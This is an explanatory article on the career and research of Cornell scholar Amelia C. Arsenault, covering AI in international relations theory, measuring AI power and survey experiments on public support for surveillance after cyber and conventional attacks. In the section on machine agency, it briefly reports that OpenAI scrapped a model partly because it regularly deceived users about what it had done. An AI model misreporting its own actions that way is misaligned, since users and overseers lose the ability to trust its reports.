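# Amelia C. Arsenault: career and research on AI, surveillance and international politics

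## Who is Amelia C. Arsenault, and where has she studied and worked?

Amelia C. Arsenault is a PhD candidate in international relations in Cornell University's Department of Government. She studies how artificial intelligence, surveillance tools and "smart city" systems affect politics between states. For the 2026-27 academic year, she is also a predoctoral fellow at the Henry A. Kissinger Center for Global Affairs at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS). The fellowship comes from the America in the World Consortium, a partnership of university centres working on American foreign policy. The Consortium's undated profile, *Amelia C. Arsenault*, is the fullest short account of her career and also lists her as a Graduate Fellow of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell's Brooks School of Public Policy.

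A PhD candidate at an American university has normally finished coursework and passed the qualifying examinations, but still has to write the dissertation. A predoctoral fellow is at about the same stage and receives support from an institution, often not their own, for a year or so while they finish the dissertation, and neither position is a faculty post.

International relations (IR) is the branch of political science that studies politics between states and across borders. Smart cities use networked sensors, cameras and data analysis to run services or policing. Municipalities lead in installing these systems and signing contracts with vendors, but their contracts can become a matter between governments because, according to Canada's intelligence service, CSIS, the technology carries a risk of attacks and interference by foreign powers. CTV News' *CSIS warns 'smart city' technology can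 open door to attacks, foreign interference* reports that the agency wanted Canada to work out the risks with its partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. CSIS also wanted intelligence on adversaries' smart-city advances, to support Canada's position when governments negotiate international technology standards.

### Posts and funding

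The earliest dated item in the record is Arsenault's *Review* (2023) of a book on AI and IR theory, published on 24 October 2023 by E-International Relations (E-IR), an open-access publisher that volunteers run. E-IR's *Author profile* describes her as a PhD student in the IR subfield of Cornell's Department of Government, working on AI, surveillance and smart cities. The Consortium lists the same three interests for the 2026-27 fellow. The change from "student" to "candidate" suggests that she passed her examinations in between, though people use the two words loosely and neither profile dates the change.

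Neither profile lists her earlier degrees, her dissertation's title or committee members, or the year she began the doctorate, so her start at Cornell can only be dated to October 2023 or earlier.

By that month she already had a Doctoral Fellowship from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), the federal agency that funds research in those fields. These competitive fellowships are meant to let doctoral students focus fully on their studies and seek out the best mentors in their field, according to TU Delft's *SSHRC Doctoral Fellowship*. Neither profile makes clear which years hers covered.

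Her second Canadian award is a scholarship from the Department of National Defence, through its Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security (MINDS) programme. Only the Consortium mentions it. Her 2023 E-IR biography names only the SSHRC fellowship, but this is weak evidence that the defence scholarship came later, because a four-sentence biography leaves things out. According to the Government of Canada's *Scholarships*, MINDS aims to develop a new generation of defence and security scholars in Canadian academia. The department and SSHRC jointly offer the scholarships at master's, doctoral and postdoctoral levels.

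The value of her award is unknown because the Consortium does not specify its year or type. In the 2026-27 competitions, a doctoral award is worth $40,000 a year for one, two or three years, and a supplement is worth $10,000 for one year, according to SSHRC's *Department of National Defence MINDS Scholarship Initiative*.

The Consortium's profile also lists her at the Tech Policy Institute, again without a starting date. The Cornell Brooks School's spring magazine (2024) describes the institute as working where national security meets technology policy, which is also a fair description of her own subject.

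### Work with Sarah Kreps

Sarah Kreps, Arsenault's most frequent known co-author, directs the institute. Kreps is the John L. Wetherill Professor in the Department of Government and an adjunct professor of law. *Sarah Kreps*, a biography from the university's online-learning arm, eCornell, lists her field as technology, national security and public policy and credits her with eight books, one of them forthcoming.

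Arsenault came to the subject from the military. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Global Affairs Expert Webinar* (2025), she recalled serving as a US Air Force officer and working with technologies that were starting to change how armed forces handled information and command. She concluded that innovation in defence always depends on trust, doctrine and how people use the machine, as well as on hardware. In 2018, by her own account, she became one of the early academic collaborators of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. A talk about GPT-2, an early text generator, had made her think of elections flooded with AI-generated propaganda.

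Kreps told the same audience that she had since changed her mind somewhat. She still worries about AI and elections, but she now thinks that cheap AI-generated content overwhelms people more than it persuades them, and that the damage comes when they stop believing anything. Her newer work is on soldiers. That summer she had interviewed NATO officers who use AI systems, and five of them told her they used different confidence levels to decide whether to accept or override a system's output. She saw this as a threat to unity of command.

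Arsenault and Kreps have two known joint works, both dated 2024. One is "AI and International Politics", a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* with no other co-authors. Arsenault's E-IR biography listed the chapter in October 2023, when the Handbook was still forthcoming. The 2024 paper *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* cites the chapter as a 2024 publication.

The other is *Cyber scares and prophylactic policies*, an article in the May 2024 issue of the *Journal of Peace Research*. Arsenault, Kreps and colleagues (2024) ran a survey experiment in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel to test whether cyberattacks make the public more willing to accept surveillance. The article lists both Arsenault and Kreps under Cornell's Government Department. The other two authors work in Israel, Keren Snider at Hadassah Academic College and the University of Haifa,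 and Daphna Canetti at Haifa.

Arsenault's name comes first on both works. The names on the chapter may simply be in alphabetical order, but those on the article are not, since Snider precedes Canetti. By convention in political science, non-alphabetical order often means that the first-named author did the largest share of the work, but no statement of contributions confirms that here.

She wrote the 2023 book review alone. The Consortium also credits her with publications in *Big Data & Society*, an academic journal, and *Harvard Business Review*, but it doesn't name any co-authors, so it is unclear whether she wrote either with Kreps.

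The two therefore share a department, an institute and two publications. This does not establish that Kreps supervised Arsenault's dissertation, since professors often publish with doctoral students they do not supervise, and neither woman's biography mentions such a role.

### A scholar with the same name

Another Amelia Arsenault, a communication scholar, has a longer publication record, and the two are easy to confuse in a search that omits the middle initial. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Amelia Arsenault* lists the communication scholar's bachelor's degree in film and history from Dartmouth College, master's from the London School of Economics and doctorate from the University of Southern California, and her later assistant professorship at Georgia State University. According to The Org's *Amelia Arsenault*, an entry in an online directory of company and agency staff, she has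 worked at the US State Department since June 2017, including as director of its Public Diplomacy Research and Evaluation Unit.

The two scholars can be confused because they work on similar subjects. The older scholar writes about digital media in politics and about public diplomacy, meaning a government's efforts to win over foreign publics. She published a study of American online diplomacy in South Africa in 2015, and she planned a book on the contractors who shape online news agendas for political clients. A careless bibliographer could attribute this work, and the older scholar's three degrees, to the Cornell candidate. The quickest way to tell them apart is the middle initial, which the Cornell scholar uses in her E-IR review, in the *Journal of Peace Research* and in her Consortium profile. Where a catalogue omits it, the affiliation shows which scholar is meant.

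## What has she argued about AI in international politics?

Arsenault discusses AI in international politics in two pieces, the Handbook chapter with Kreps and her October 2023 book review. The chapter seems to present AI mainly as making states better at what they already do. In the review, she wants IR scholars to go further and consider whether AI challenges their theories, including the assumption that states are the actors that matter.

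### The Handbook chapter

"AI and International Politics", by Arsenault and Kreps, is chapter 47 of 49 in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (Bullock, Chen and colleagues, 2025). According to the publisher's listing, it is in the ninth and last section, "International Politics and AI Governance". The other six chapters in that section cover narrower subjects, such as US-China rivalry, the European Union or NATO, so theirs is the general survey. Other contributors wrote the Handbook's chapters on surveillance and smart cities, the topics closest to Arsenault's doctoral research.

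The Handbook came out online well before it was printed. One bibliography lists it as Bullock and Hudson (2022), *The Oxford handbook on AI governance*, while a bookseller's entry for Young, Hudson and colleagues (2024), *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, dates the hardback to October 2024. Neither dates the chapter, but it was probably online by October 2023, when Arsenault's E-IR biography listed it. She and Kreps may well have written it before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

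The publisher and an undated contents list, *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance, Table of Contents*, both name Kreps as first author, so the reverse order in later citations is not evidence of who did more of the work.

This account of the chapter's argument is second-hand, based on three citations of the chapter in the 2024 essay *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* by Swati Srivastava of Purdue University and Justin Bullock, then at Texas A&M.

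Srivastava and Bullock first cite Arsenault and Kreps for the idea that AI is an "enabling force" for states, one that promises to improve their capabilities and competitiveness. They credit the same phrase to a 2018 article by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, so Arsenault and Kreps probably took it from him. By their account, Horowitz argues that AI is more like electricity than like any particular weapon.

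They also cite the chapter's example of the International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation that launched an AI system to advise its members on negotiating trade agreements and contracts. The system's users are companies and lobbyists, so the chapter covers more than governments.

The third citation is critical. Srivastava and Bullock count the chapter among overviews that are "skeptical of AI's unforeseen transformative potential". They discuss it in only one clause, but they seem to object that Arsenault and Kreps expect AI to strengthen the existing players and doubt that it will produce changes nobody has predicted. Srivastava and Bullock separately criticize a different chapter, by Horowitz and two co-authors, for focusing too much on states.

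In their own account, companies and AI agents also hold power. They sort power into three kinds. Instrumental power is direct influence over what someone does, structural power comes from a position that sets other people's options, and discursive power shapes what people want or regard as normal. They look for each kind in violence, markets and rights. A company has instrumental power when it uses AI to monitor its employees, and structural power when it owns the computing resources that everyone else needs. It has discursive power when its video doorbells make it seem normal to watch the neighbours.

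Their clearest case of AI agents is high-frequency trading, in which algorithms decide what to buy and sell. Many people think such trading played a prominent role in the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index briefly fell by 1,000 points. Srivastava and Bullock argue that scholars already attribute agency to non-human things such as bureaucracies and international organisations, and should treat AI agents the same way.

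The disagreement is probably smaller than the word "skeptical" suggests. Srivastava and Bullock do not expect technology companies to replace states either; they expect the two to cooperate and compete at once. In 2024 they conceded that AI agents could not yet do most of the tasks that matter in markets. Bullock also co-edited the Handbook and oversaw the section containing the chapter, so he knew the chapter well and was hardly hostile to it.

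AI could be an enabling force and still have large effects, as electricity did when it transformed economies and armies. If AI helps some states far more than others, it could reorder world politics without adding a new kind of actor. We can't tell from a one-clause criticism whether Arsenault and Kreps consider that possibility.

### The review of a book on AI and IR theory

Arsenault sets out her thinking much more fully in her review of *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories* (2023), by two scholars at the University of Johannesburg, Ndzendze and Marwala. Ndzendze and Marwala ask whether AI calls for a new theory of international relations. They go through nine existing theories and think these remain useful with some modification.

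Arsenault calls the project ambitious. She objects that it leaves too much out, not that it is inaccurate. She concedes that criticising a book for its omissions would normally be unfair, but argues that these omissions include concepts central to the theories under discussion.

Realism, the first theory she takes up, holds that states compete for power because no higher authority protects them. Arsenault objects that the realism chapter leaves out the debate about machine agency. She cites Ryan Kiggins, who argues that IR scholars must reconsider what an international "actor" is because weapons and decision systems are increasingly autonomous. This would challenge both main branches of realism, since classical realists trace conflict to human nature, which machines lack, and structural realists trace it to an international system in which unified states are nearly the only actors.

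The objection is fair when applied to machines. Ndzendze and Marwala admit that realists will struggle with a world in which corporations produce much of the AI, and Arsenault credits them for noticing the role of "Big Tech". But a company is still a group of people with interests, and Ndzendze and Marwala's realism chapter does not address the separate possibility that a machine's decisions might matter in their own right.

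Liberalism is the view that trade, democratic government and international institutions can lead states to cooperate. In this chapter, the authors observe that AI and democracy seem to be negatively correlated. Arsenault finds this plausible but wants to know the mechanism, since democracy could have declined for unrelated reasons while AI spread. Showing that AI contributed requires tracing the steps, for example from cheaper monitoring to earlier arrests of organisers to weaker opposition parties. She points to a large literature on repression, surveillance, inequality and disinformation that could have supplied such steps.

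She also complains that Ndzendze and Marwala expect democracies and autocracies to approach AI differently without specifying how. That seems too strong, because their chapter on liberalism includes a table of the niches and setbacks of different regime types in AI development, and a diagram relating deepfakes to the democratic peace thesis, the claim that democracies rarely fight one another. But comparing how well regimes develop AI does not explain how they use it on their own citizens, and that use matters more for "digital authoritarianism", her concern here.

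Dependency theorists argue that poor countries stay poor because the world economy ties them to rich ones on unequal terms. Arsenault is surprised that a chapter on this theory omits the badly treated workers who train AI systems, the near-monopoly of American technology firms, and the instability that rapid automation could cause. These workers label images and check outputs, often in poorer countries for companies in richer ones, so their situation closely fits the theory.

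The chapter's design helps to explain the gap. Ndzendze and Marwala use World Economic Forum data for 2009 to 2017 to chart ten high-scoring and ten low-scoring countries, from Denmark and Singapore to Chad and Nepal. National scores do not show who labels data for whom, and the United States, home of the firms she has in mind, is not among the twenty. Ndzendze and Marwala do discuss automation and inequality in their introduction, but only briefly.

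Constructivists hold that shared ideas, norms and identities shape what states want, so the same weapon can alarm a state when a rival has it and reassure it when an ally does. Arsenault argues that the book's discussion of constructivism doesn't seriously address how people interact with machines, how local history affects technology, or how technology and society shape each other. The book covers constructivism, postcolonial theory, feminism and green theory in a single chapter of about sixteen pages, so its treatment of them was likely to be thin.

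She also praises the book for reminding readers that politics shaped AI research as far back as the Cold War, and for concluding that no single theory can account for everything AI does to war, trade and international order. The book recommends combining theories, an approach that political scientists call "analytical eclecticism", and she calls this a pragmatic way forward. The approach also suits her objections, because a realist can explain why two governments race to buy surveillance systems but will have little to offer on why one public accepts them and another does not.

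Others in the field share Arsenault's impatience with familiar frameworks. In *تكنولوجيات الذكاء الاصطناعي وحقل العلاقات الدولية*, Ingvild Bode reviewed the literature on AI in international relations (IR) and asked whether scholars need new analytical frameworks. She found that much of the work still uses well-established IR concepts, and that the balance of power is one of its four main themes.

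### Can anyone count AI power?

The balance of power is also the subject of Arsenault's most specific objection. Ndzendze and Marwala propose a formula for an "AI balance of power" between two countries. In simplified form it is:

AI balance of power = (innovation score + AI patents + technology exports) − the rival's total

The innovation score averages published ratings such as the World Economic Forum's. The patents counted are those with industrial and military uses that the country exclusively owns and has deployed in the past ten years. The exports term is technology's share of the country's exports, adjusted for change from the previous year. In the paper's example, a country scores 7, 20 and 50 on the three measures, for a total of 77. Its rival's total is 60, so the result is 17.

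Arsenault accepts that a strong domestic industry helps a state obtain new technology, but she objects that algorithms and software, unlike tanks or steel, are immaterial and largely invisible. Patents also differ greatly in purpose and in what they make possible, so counting them treats very different patents as equal.

Suppose that countries A and B both have an innovation score of 5, 100 deployed patents and a technology export share of 20. Each totals 125, so the formula gives a balance of zero. But A's patents all cover small improvements to warehouse robots, while ten of B's let drones navigate and find targets when an enemy jams their signals. B has a military advantage that the formula doesn't measure. If A deploys 30 more warehouse patents, it moves 30 points ahead, although its armed forces are no stronger.

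Ndzendze and Marwala could reply that they count only deployed patents with industrial or military uses, a restriction that Arsenault's summary leaves out. This would exclude many worthless patents, but it would not distinguish a minor military patent from a major one. Applying the restriction would require knowing which patented methods armies use, and governments tend to keep that secret. Companies and armies may also choose not to patent their best methods, since a patent makes an invention public.

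The formula has two other faults that she doesn't raise. It adds a rating, a number of patents and a percentage as if they were the same kind of quantity. A large country could have thousands of patents, so the other two terms would hardly affect the result. The authors also write that a positive score means the country is behind its rival, but then interpret the positive 17 in their example as a lead.

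Her broader suggestion, that AI's immateriality makes states' capabilities hard to predict, is less convincing. Advanced AI needs enormous numbers of chips, housed in buildings that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. The research group Epoch AI estimates the capacity of such buildings from outside. For a site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* combines satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and information about the chips. Blurred colours over the cooling fans show that the fans are turning, which helps date each building's opening. It estimates that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips and 170 megawatts of power for the computing equipment.

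An H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak number of operations per second divided by the H100's, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. This addresses part of the problem that Arsenault found in patents because it gives better chips more weight, though ChinaTalk warns that peak speed alone is an incomplete measure.

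These counts differ greatly between countries. The Huawei site has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of its research updated in November 2026. Two sites may not be representative, but the national gap is also large. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

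Counting chips still has limits. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips were smuggled into China through 2025, and its middle estimate would be about a third of China's total. A chip count also does not show how the chips are used, since the same ones can run a shopping assistant or analyse drone footage. And companies own much of the capacity. Five American firms held an estimated 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, and it is unclear how much of that the US government could direct in a crisis.

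So her objection holds against this formula but not against measurement in general. She criticised the counting of AI "outputs", which Ndzendze and Marwala chose to count. Computing capacity is an input. Their chapter mentions two more, research funding and the number of AI engineers relative to population, but the formula includes neither. A better index would start with such inputs and treat patents as weak supporting evidence.

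### Machine agency in 2023 and 2026

Two of the review's statements about the technology have aged less well. Arsenault approved of the book's distinction between "narrow" AI, which learns a specific task, and "general" AI, which could apply what it learned in one situation to entirely different problems. According to the book, the systems then in use were narrow, and so gave no reason to fear that superintelligent machines would soon replace traditional actors. She welcomed this as a caution against hype that might mislead policymakers.

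She also wrote, on 24 October 2023, that AI was "not currently capable of independent action beyond its programmed instructions" and therefore could not have agency. She praised the authors for refusing to describe it in human terms.

Both statements are hard to apply to the AI agents of 2026. OpenAI launched its Dots in September and opened them to subscribers on a cheaper plan in December. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, without waiting for a request. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises the journalist Casey Newton's test of one. The agent turned down a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped complete an insurance form by finding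 the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents.

Nobody programmed those steps one by one, and a system that can do all of these jobs is not narrow in the sense the review used. According to the same article, OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done, which OpenAI plainly did not instruct it to do. "Programmed instructions" was already a loose description in 2023, because developers train language models on examples rather than writing rules for each response.

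It doesn't follow that AI agents are now actors in world politics. Newton's agent acted on his behalf, using his accounts and calendar, and he could switch it off. If it had accepted the radio invitation by mistake, the station would have complained to him. An actor in world politics, in the usual sense, pursues its own aims, and governments have to deal with it directly. Even the largest companies don't meet the formal standard because, as Srivastava and Bullock point out, they can't join the United Nations or sign a peace treaty.

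Under the looser standard that they apply to bureaucracies, something can be an agent if it pursues goals, acquires resources and affects its surroundings, whether or not any government recognises it. An AI system running part of a state's cyber defences might qualify if it began taking steps that its operators neither ordered nor wanted, but a shopping agent would not, however capable it was.

In a middle case, AI affects a government's most serious decisions, but the government remains the actor. Erskine and Miller (2026) introduce a collection of articles on AI and the decision to go to war, limited to existing technologies. A realist could regard such a system as another part of the state, like a general staff or an intelligence agency, though this view is harder to maintain if leaders follow recommendations they cannot check. Arsenault's 2023 description of AI is out of date, but this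 is the kind of case she thought the realism chapter should have considered.

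## What do her studies of surveillance and other technologies show?

In her 2023 review, Arsenault asked scholars who link AI to the decline of democracy to show the steps by which one leads to the other. Her main empirical study tests one possible step. Governments often justify surveillance as protection against attack, so an attack might make the public more willing to accept it. Arsenault and her colleagues found that support for surveillance differed considerably between countries, but did not depend on whether the attack was cyber or conventional, or whether it killed anyone.

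### How the experiment worked

Research had long associated conventional terrorism with greater support for surveillance, but it was unclear whether cyberattacks would have the same effect. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, suggested that a cyberattack might alarm people more than a bomb because it is unfamiliar and the attacker is often unknown, or less because cyberattacks have so rarely killed anyone. Kreps and a colleague had earlier found the public reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack, even one as damaging as a conventional attack.

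Arsenault and her co-authors used survey experiments, which are randomised trials built into a questionnaire. Researchers randomly divide respondents into groups, give each group a different text or video, and then ask everyone the same questions. With enough respondents, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics and all other traits, even those nobody measured. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to what respondents read or watched.

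The attacks varied in type (conventional or cyber) and in outcome (lethal or non-lethal), which gives four combinations. The effect of type is the difference between two averages:

Effect of type = average support after the two cyberattacks − average support after the two conventional attacks

The effect of outcome is calculated the same way, by comparing lethal and non-lethal attacks. A design like this can also show whether deaths matter more in one type of attack than in the other. Respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel gave their views on several surveillance tactics, including CCTV cameras.

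### What the null result means

In the experiment, neither the type of attack nor its outcome had a detectable effect on support for surveillance. Because participants were randomly assigned to see different attacks, this result supports a causal conclusion.

Whether an effect is detectable depends on the sample size, and the article's abstract gives no sample sizes or effect estimates. Shandler and colleagues' experiment, which had a very similar design, had about 370 people in each group, or about 120 per group in each country. With typical variation in answers on a six-point scale, two groups of 370 would need to differ by about 0.17 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance, and two groups of 120 by about 0.3 points. An experiment of that size could rule out a large effect but could easily miss a small one, especially within a single country.

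The result also doesn't show that attacks leave support for surveillance unchanged, because it compares attacks with one another. If all four attacks had raised support by half a point, type and outcome would still have made no difference. Testing whether attacks affect support requires a control group that sees none, and the abstract reports no such comparison.

### Differences between countries

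Israelis generally supported every form of surveillance more, whichever attack they had seen. Britons strongly supported CCTV. Americans were generally the least supportive, and the differences were most notable for cameras.

Random assignment can't explain these gaps, because researchers can't assign nationality at random. Israelis may be more favourable because they live with a more persistent threat of terrorism, but they also differ from Americans in politics, military service and trust in the state. The samples may differ too. Shandler and colleagues recruited through a separate online panel in each country, and their Israeli respondents leaned further right than the others. In *Terrorism, Perceived Threat, and Support for Surveillance* (2025), an Israeli experiment using virtual reality, support for surveillance rose by 0.28 points on a six-point scale with each step from left to centre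 to right. If the samples in Arsenault's study differed in political leaning, that could explain part of the gap between countries.

The gap between Britons and Americans on cameras may owe as much to British enthusiasm as to American reluctance, since Britons have lived with CCTV in town centres for decades. The virtual reality study describes how the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) monitored activists and anti-war protesters during the Cold War, and how Edward Snowden's disclosures later made citizens suspicious of security programmes. This history could help explain American reluctance, but Snowden's disclosures were mainly about phone and internet data, so their effect should be a wider gap on the monitoring of communications than on cameras.

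The camera results complicate another of the article's findings, that participants did not differentiate between surveillance tactics. If Britons rate cameras highly and Americans rate them poorly, the ratings could cancel out in a cross-country average, making cameras look no different from other tactics. A government deciding whether to install cameras should therefore look at its own country's figures.

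Arsenault and colleagues see implications for international cooperation, since allies that want to respond jointly to cyberattacks may find that one public accepts a measure that another does not. The null result also suggests that governments shouldn't count on a particularly deadly attack to close the gap. That is a reasonable inference from a survey, but a real attack brings weeks of news coverage and speeches by political leaders, and an experiment can reproduce very little of that.

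### Why did deaths matter for retaliation?

Shandler and colleagues varied the same two features of an attack in the same three countries, and found clear effects. Of their 2,028 participants, 180 took part in a pilot and 1,848 in the main experiment on 14–17 October 2018. Participants outside the control group watched a professionally made breaking-news report carrying a real broadcaster's branding, such as that of Sky News in Britain. In the lethal versions, an attack derailed a train, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In the non-lethal versions, the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards.

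Participants then rated their support for missile strikes and cyber strikes on the attacker on a scale of 1 to 6. Support was about 0.4 points lower among those who had seen the non-lethal cyberattack than among those who had seen the lethal conventional attack. When the cyberattack killed people, support for retaliation was as high as after a conventional attack. Israelis and Britons accounted for most of this pattern, while Americans' answers hardly varied.

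The result may differ from Arsenault's because people were deciding different things. Shandler and colleagues found that anger explained a substantial part of the link between seeing an attack and wanting to strike back, whereas anxiety and perceived threat did not. They also cite older research in which fear and anxiety increased support for precautions such as surveillance and reduced support for military action. Deaths could therefore make people want revenge without changing their views on surveillance cameras.

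This explanation is plausible but incomplete. All four news reports raised anxiety as well as anger, compared with the control group. If anxiety increases support for surveillance, every attack should have increased that support somewhat, but comparing the attacks with one another can't test this.

Even a control group may not provide a neutral baseline. In a study by Shandler and colleagues, control participants saw no report, yet they supported retaliation as strongly as people who had watched a report of a deadly attack. The researchers suspected that the control participants were imagining a mass-casualty attack, and a follow-up experiment with 737 people confirmed this. Questions about surveillance need not mention an attack, so they may be less prone to this problem.

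The two studies are so alike that they might share data. Canetti co-authored both, and Shandler and colleagues thank Snider for advice. Their participants also completed a long questionnaire that included political attitudes, but they do not mention surveillance questions, and nothing else confirms an overlap. If the same people watched the same reports, differences in the samples or videos could not explain why deaths changed views of retaliation but not of surveillance.

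### A conflicting result from Britain

The most direct challenge comes from *Experimenting with Threat* (Snider, Hefetz and colleagues, 2025), whose team included two of Arsenault's co-authors, Canetti and Shandler. In its two experiments, British participants saw news reports of cyber or conventional terrorism against infrastructure. Only lethal attacks raised support for surveillance, and perceived threats to security and the economy helped explain the effect. Both studies asked about surveillance and included Britons, so a difference in subject can't account for the disagreement.

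Different comparisons might explain the conflicting findings about lethality. Suppose a lethal attack raises support by 0.30 points over a control group and a non-lethal attack raises it by 0.15, with a margin of error of 0.20 on every comparison. Only the lethal attack has a statistically significant effect, but the 0.15-point difference between the two attacks is within the margin of error. One research team could correctly report that only lethal attacks raised support, and another could report from the same numbers that lethality made no significant difference.

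Another possibility is that deaths do affect British opinion, but including Americans and Israelis hid the effect. The Americans' answers on retaliation barely changed, which makes this more likely. The British experiments don't settle whether lethality matters for surveillance, but they provide no new support for the idea that cyberattacks have an effect of their own.

### Other policies and a more vivid attack

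An earlier Israeli experiment conflicts less with Arsenault's than its main finding suggests. Snider, Shandler and colleagues (2021), in *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies*, showed 1,022 Israelis simulated television reports of lethal or non-lethal cyberattacks on national infrastructure. Exposure increased support for strict cybersecurity regulation, and participants' sense of threat explained the increase. People who saw reports of lethal attacks tended to favour making the government alert citizens to cyberattacks, while those who saw reports of non-lethal attacks leaned more towards oversight policies.

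These policies differ from surveillance. A duty to warn the public does not reduce citizens' privacy, and many people who oppose government monitoring would welcome it. Someone could easily become more supportive of cybersecurity rules after an attack without wanting more cameras.

The virtual reality experiment included questions about surveillance and used a much more vivid stimulus than a news report. Snider's and Canetti's initials appear in its list of contributors. In March 2021, 163 Jewish Israelis came to a laboratory one at a time and put on a headset that showed them a railway station from a bench. Two of the three groups saw the arriving train derail, overturn and explode, and heard passengers screaming. They then heard a news broadcast that blamed either hackers or a bomb and reported seven deaths in both cases. The control group watched the train arrive safely and heard a report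 about the purchase of new railcars.

Participants then answered one question about security cameras and one about state monitoring of private conversations on social networks, and the researchers averaged the answers. On a scale from 1 to 6, support averaged 3.69 after the bomb, 3.53 after the hack and 3.30 in the control group. The differences were not statistically significant.

This fits Arsenault's finding, but the groups were small, with 59 people in the bomb group and 45 in the control group. Their averages differed by 0.39 points, and with groups this size, the difference would need to be nearly half a point to distinguish it from chance. The experiment could therefore have missed a meaningful rise in support after an attack. The averages do suggest that Israeli support for surveillance still had room to rise.

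*Terrorism, Perceived Threat, and Support for Surveillance* puts more weight on a different result. Participants also rated how seriously terrorism and other dangers threatened Israel. Among those who gave low ratings, the bomb produced more support for surveillance than the hack. Among those who gave ratings of 4 or more out of 6, the two attacks produced similar support. The statistical model has this form:

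Gap between bomb and hack = b₁ + b₃ × perceived threat

The estimate of b₃ was −0.40, so the gap shrinks by 0.4 points with each extra point of perceived threat. This would suggest that people distinguish between attacks when they feel fairly safe but not when they feel endangered. If so, an average across everyone could hide a real effect.

But participants rated the threat after the simulation, which seems to have raised the ratings slightly. People who still feel safe after watching a bombing may differ from those who still feel safe after a hack, so comparing the two groups loses some of the protection of random assignment. A stronger test would need many more participants and would measure perceived threat before they put on the headset.

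None of these three studies is known to share data with Arsenault's. The virtual reality experiment recruited its own participants for the laboratory, and the 2021 experiment was entirely Israeli. The British experiments share authors with a three-country survey and could overlap with its British part, but that is unconfirmed.

### Other publications and smart cities

The America in the World Consortium biography gives no titles for her *Big Data & Society* and *Harvard Business Review* publications.

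Her known publications report no findings about smart cities. The closest evidence is the result on CCTV, which is of limited use for judging newer systems. A person may accept an ordinary camera outside a shop but object to a network that recognises people's faces and tracks them across a city, particularly if a foreign company runs it.
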